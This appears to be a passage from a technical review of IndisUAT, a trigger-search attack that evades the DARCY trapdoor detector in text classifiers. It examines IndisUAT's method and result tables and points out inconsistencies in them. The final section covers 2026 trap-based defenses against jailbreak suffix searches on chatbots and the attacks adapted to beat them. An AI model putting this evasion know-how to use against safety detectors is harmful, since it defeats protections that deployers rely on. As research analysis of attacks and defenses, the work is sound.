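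where $G(x)$ stands for the detector's outputs on the ordinary texts and $G(t_{adv}; x)$ for its outputs once the trigger is present. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the trigger moves the classifier's predictions from the original ones, so here the attacker wants a high loss. In the standard search, the loss refers to the target class and the attacker wants it low.

The formula above follows Peng and colleagues' algorithm, which differs from their printed objective. The objective minimizes the similarity, but the algorithm keeps only triggers whose similarity is high enough to pass a limit, and doesn't use the similarity again after that. They explain that triggers with less ordinary scores tend to be stronger, and that the limit balances strength against the risk of detection. But their appendix describes the goal as outputs "very similar" to those for the original texts, which is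 the opposite of minimizing similarity.

In one example, the standard search found the trigger "nutt", which flipped a prediction from positive to negative, but DARCY detected it. IndisUAT found "butt", which also flipped the prediction and went undetected. A three-word example is "seek leak zone".

The meaning of the 0.8 limit depends on what the detector returns. If it returned only the probability that a text contains a trigger, the cosine would be useless. A trigger that raised this probability from 2% to 98% for every text would give two proportional lists of numbers, with a similarity of 1. The test makes sense if the detector returns two probabilities per text, one for "ordinary" and one for "attacked". Suppose it gives ordinary texts the pair $(1, 0)$ and texts with the trigger the pair $(1-p, p)$. The condition then becomes

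$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + p^2}} \geq 0.8, \quad \text{or} \quad p \leq \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

Under this reading, IndisUAT accepts any trigger that keeps a typical text's estimated probability of being an attack slightly below 50%. That is enough to pass a detector with a 50% threshold, though some individual texts will still exceed it. Peng and colleagues recommend a limit close to 1 when a classifier has more than ten trapdoors, because the detector is then more sensitive. A limit of 0.99 would lower the highest acceptable $p$ to about 12%.

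An attacker could instead use the detector's score as a weighted penalty, but the search could then still choose a trapdoor word harmful enough to outweigh its suspicious score. A fixed limit removes such words from the search, so the attacker has to rely on the classifier's natural weaknesses.

IndisUAT may also search more widely than the standard method. As printed, the algorithm keeps every partial trigger that passes the limit and extends each one at the next position. With 20 candidates per position and three positions, it could test up to 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 triggers per batch, compared with 60 for the standard search. Peng and colleagues say they use beam search and pruning to reduce the work, but they don't give the number of candidates. They also gave the search a vocabulary of 330,000 words, which increases the chances of finding one that evades the detector.

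### Detection with five trapdoors

Peng and colleagues used five trapdoors, with the same four test sets and three types of classifier as Le and colleagues. They averaged the results over at least five runs. Each cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Test set | Classifier | Unchanged attack | IndisUAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 100.0% / 7.9% | 36.1% / 19.6% |
| MR | CNN | 99.5% / 7.9% | 1.7% / 3.2% |
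| MR | BERT | 91.7% / 13.0% | 49.8% / 30.5% |
| SJ | RNN | 94.0% / 9.3% | 48.5% / 10.3% |
| SJ | CNN | 99.8% / 13.7% | 9.2% / 10.1% |
| SJ | BERT | 85.0% / 26.5% | 57.6% / 56.9% |
| SST | RNN | 94.3% / 29.0% | 53.5% / 50.9% |
| SST | CNN | 100.0% / 7.2% | 8.2% / 3.4% |
| SST | BERT | 89.4% / 1.6% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| AG News | RNN | 100.0% / 41.3% | 28.6% / 11.6% |
| AG News | CNN | 100.0% / 8.9% | 6.4% / 8.3% |
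| AG News | BERT | 91.1% / 27.5% | 32.4% / 13.1% |

The detector did worst on the CNN. It caught fewer than 10% of attacked texts on every test set, and on three of the four it flagged attacked texts slightly less often than ordinary ones. On the recurrent network and BERT, the TPR mostly stayed between 29% and 58%, but the FPR was often nearly as high. The clearest exception was the recurrent network on SJ, where the detector caught about half of the attacked texts and flagged 10% of the ordinary ones. The average gap between the TPR and the FPR across all twelve settings shrank from 79 points to less than 10.

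The CNN result is surprising because Le and colleagues had found that, on CNNs, using five trapdoors instead of one reduced the effect of an attacker's access to the detector. IndisUAT is probably a stronger attack than the one they used, though differences in how the two groups trained their detectors could also explain some of the difference in results.

### Harm to the classifier

A trigger that escapes the detector is useful only if it still causes the classifier to mislabel texts. The next table shows the classifier's accuracy without a trigger and under both attacks. The last column gives the share of attacked texts that are mislabeled and also pass the detector. Peng and colleagues do not report this share, but their figures limit its range if they measured accuracy and detection on the same texts. On MR with a recurrent network, for example, the classifier mislabeled 75.5% of the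 attacked texts and the detector flagged 36.1%. Even if every flagged text was also mislabeled, at least 39% were both mislabeled and unflagged.

| Test set | Classifier | No trigger | Unchanged attack | IndisUAT | Wrong and unflagged under IndisUAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 77.7% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 39–64% |
| MR | CNN | 75.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98% |
| MR | BERT | 81.1% | 64.4% | 15.5% | 35–50% |
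| SJ | RNN | 89.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 44–52% |
| SJ | CNN | 86.8% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 79–88% |
| SJ | BERT | 93.1% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 0–42% |
| SST | RNN | 78.3% | 0.8% | 36.9% | 10–47% |
| SST | CNN | 76.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 90–92% |
| SST | BERT | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| AG News | RNN | 85.9% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 19–47% |
| AG News | CNN | 84.8% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 60–67% |
| AG News | BERT | 88.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 5–37% |

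IndisUAT defeats DARCY almost completely on the CNN. On MR, about 98% of attacked texts get a wrong label and no warning. Some of these errors would occur without a trigger, since the classifiers mislabel 7% to 25% of ordinary texts, but that hardly changes the result.

On the recurrent network, the unchanged attack lowered accuracy to 2% on average, while IndisUAT lowered it only to 30%. DARCY therefore still offers some protection there, because attackers must use weaker triggers to evade it. Evasion weakened the attack most on AG News, where the attacker has 20 planted words to avoid.

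With BERT, the reverse happened on two test sets, MR and SJ, where IndisUAT did far more damage than the unchanged attack even though its triggers had to satisfy an additional condition. The unchanged attack could have used any of those triggers too, so it must have missed much better ones. IndisUAT's wider search could explain why it found them.

IndisUAT's triggers also lowered the accuracy of every adversarially trained model that Peng and colleagues tested, on average most for BERT.

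### False alarms that change with the attack

The FPR is measured on ordinary texts, which contain no trigger, so it shouldn't depend on the attack. But on AG News with a recurrent network, it was 41.3% in the test of the unchanged attack and 11.6% in the test of IndisUAT. The detector evidently flagged texts much less readily in the second test, and part of the fall in the TPR from 100% to 28.6% may come from this rather than from the attack.

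The variation is wider still in tests of three other attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which replace up to three words in each text separately instead of searching for one trigger for all texts. DARCY could not distinguish the attacked texts from ordinary ones, as its TPR and FPR were within 0.2 points of each other in every setting. This is expected, because these attacks don't search for a universal pattern and so nothing would lead them to a trapdoor. But with BERT, both rates were about 99% or more on all four test sets. The same nominal defense flagged 13% of ordinary film reviews in one test and 99% in another. Peng and colleagues do not explain this difference. They may have trained a new detector for each attack, chosen a new threshold each time, or prepared the ordinary texts differently.

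The most extreme result was for BERT on SST, where the detector flagged every text under IndisUAT, attacked or not. This made the detector useless to the defender, but the attack did not evade it. If a detector gives ordinary and attacked texts the same score, the similarity limit excludes no triggers and IndisUAT becomes an ordinary trigger search, which would explain why it cut accuracy to zero.

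The baseline for this setting is also doubtful. The TPR of 89.4% and FPR of 1.6% listed for the unchanged attack are identical to those Le and colleagues published for the rank-skipping search in the same setting. This may be a coincidence, or the figures may describe a different detector from the one IndisUAT was tested against.

Peng and colleagues write that on BERT, IndisUAT lowered accuracy by at least 27.3% and the TPR by at least 27.4% on all test sets. Neither claim matches their own results, in which accuracy fell by 25.3 points on AG News and the TPR rose by 10.6 points on SST. They correctly report that accuracy fell by at least 33.3 points and the TPR by at least 40.8 points for the recurrent network, and by at least 51.6 and 90.6 points for the CNN.

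Peng and colleagues may also have attacked a poor copy of DARCY. Even in tests of the unchanged attack, their detectors raised about five times as many false alarms as the originals. A detector that gives many ordinary texts high scores is easier to evade, because a trigger only needs to match those scores. This could explain the result for the recurrent network on SST, where the detector flagged half of all ordinary texts during the IndisUAT test. It doesn't explain the CNN results on MR and SST, where the detector flagged only 3.2% and 3.4% of ordinary texts while IndisUAT was evading it, close to the original false positive rates of 1.1% and 2.4%.

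One possible cause of the higher FPRs is the trapdoor ratio, which Le and colleagues recommended keeping low. Peng and colleagues describe DARCY without this ratio, and taken literally, their description means that DARCY alters every text from the other classes. They may have shortened the description, but if they did train this way, their classifier and detector would have differed considerably from the version Le and colleagues recommended.

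### What the attacker needs to know

IndisUAT takes both the classifier and the detector as inputs and uses the classifier's gradient to find candidate words, so it doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' description of it as a black-box attack. The detector can remain a black box, because the search uses only its outputs. The attacker still needs to run the detector on many candidate triggers, which is the access that Le and colleagues gave their oracle attacker.

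The label may refer to transfer, where an attacker finds triggers on one model and uses them on another. Peng and colleagues tested this in natural language inference by searching for triggers on one model and trying them on two others. For pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, average accuracy fell by 89 points on the original model and by 89 and 84 points on the others. In the same order, the drops were 72, 64 and 34 points for neutral pairs, but only 13, 9 and 11 for contradictory pairs. In reading comprehension, triggers for "who" questions lowered the F1 score to 11.4% on the model used for the search and to 3.5% on a version with different word vectors.

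None of these models had a DARCY detector. The tests confirm earlier findings that universal triggers transfer, but they don't show that a trigger tuned to one detector evades another. Peng and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they write that IndisUAT is highly transferable "if the information of the detector is fully obtained".

IndisUAT has not been tested with a substitute detector. In Le and colleagues' tests, DARCY with five or more trapdoors mostly withstood attackers who used one, because the substitute could detect only the trapdoors that the attacker had found. IndisUAT's similarity limit would not obviously help, since the substitute would not flag an undiscovered trapdoor. Testing the combination would show whether keeping the detector secret protects DARCY from IndisUAT or leaves it with little protection.

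### Why more trapdoors do not help

Against attackers without detector access, a defender can respond to a better search by planting more trapdoors. IndisUAT limits this strategy in two ways.

The attack still works when there are many trapdoors. With 20 trapdoors, IndisUAT lowered BERT's accuracy by 38.2 points on MR and 37.8 on SJ, and the detector's TPR by 53.1 and 31.9 points, assuming these percentages are points like the others. With five, accuracy fell by 65.6 and 43.8 points and the TPR by 41.9 and 27.4. The extra trapdoors thus made the attack less harmful, especially on MR, but no easier to detect. The smaller accuracy loss would make sense if more trapdoors leave the attacker fewer strong triggers to choose from. Peng and colleagues found that the number of trapdoors mattered less for BERT than for the other two networks.

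Second, trapdoors damage the classifier. With 50 of them, the CNN's accuracy on ordinary text fell by 34.64%. Whether this means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, the CNN would score between 41% and 57% on the two-class test sets, roughly the same as guessing. The detector also gets worse because it uses the classifier's output. Peng and colleagues observe that it can't separate attacked from ordinary texts well when the classifier's accuracy is low.

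The formula for planting trapdoors implies that every altered text carries all of a class's trapdoors. If so, a 21-word review with 50 planted words is 70% trapdoor words, and training on many such texts could easily spoil a small network. Planting only a few trapdoors in each copy might do less harm, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

It is less certain how many trapdoors make the damage unacceptable. Le and colleagues found only small losses with five per class. Peng and colleagues describe the decline as sharp but quantify only the drop at 50. A defender who follows Le and colleagues' advice to plant 30 against a strong rank-skipping search may already lose a good deal of accuracy.

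### Replications and possible countermeasures

Nobody appears to have published a replication of IndisUAT, a reply from DARCY's inventors or a defense designed to stop the attack. The effect on the CNN is large enough that the main result is unlikely to be an accident, and the result agrees with what Le and colleagues found when they gave an attacker the detector. The exact figures for the recurrent network and BERT are less reliable. A replication could run Le and colleagues' public code, use the same detector and threshold for every attack, and count the texts that the classifier mislabels and the detector fails to flag.

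Such a test could also add a second kind of defense. IndisUAT's triggers have to pass DARCY's detector but need not be fluent English. For example, "wolken mitzi cops" follows a sentence about a character named Mitchell and is unrelated to it. An outlier-word filter might well remove these words before they reached the classifier. The attacker would then need a trigger that is harmful, fluent and able to pass DARCY's detector, and requiring fluency alone usually makes triggers weaker.

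Peng and colleagues argue that their triggers are inconspicuous because they change a text's meaning less than DARCY's own trapdoors do. Measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, texts with trapdoors had an average similarity to the originals of 0.74 to 0.83, lower than texts with triggers. However, if the trapdoor texts contained all five trapdoor words, they could have scored lower because they had five added words instead of the triggers' three.

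### Traps for suffix searches in large language models

Attackers often search for a suffix that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request, and two defenses from 2026 set traps for this search. In Snare, Du and colleagues train the model so that suffixes with rare planted tokens attract the search but rarely produce harmful answers. An attack should either fail or carry these tokens as a fingerprint. Across five attacks on three models, 8.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 53% on undefended models, and 1.0% of attempts succeeded untraced.

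The adapted attacks used only the GCG search on one model. None succeeded, even when the attacker knew and avoided every planted token, but in that case only 1% of the resulting suffixes carried the fingerprint. This matters because another attack, Transfer, succeeded in 30% of attempts and was detected only by the fingerprint. Du and colleagues did not test Transfer with the planted tokens barred.

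*Training with Honeypots* describes a method that discourages all harmful answers but teaches the model to prefer useless ones, called honeypots, to usable ones. The adapted attacker was a language model that learned to write jailbreaks through reinforcement learning. Honeypot training lowered its success rate in three of four settings, for example from 78.6% to 59.9% on Llama-3 8B with a simple base defense. In the fourth setting, which used the same model with a stronger defense called circuit breaking, the rate rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. This attacker's reward came from an automated judge that honeypots often fool. A different attack optimized input vectors directly for usable harmful answers, and honeypot training made the model more vulnerable to it in three of four settings.
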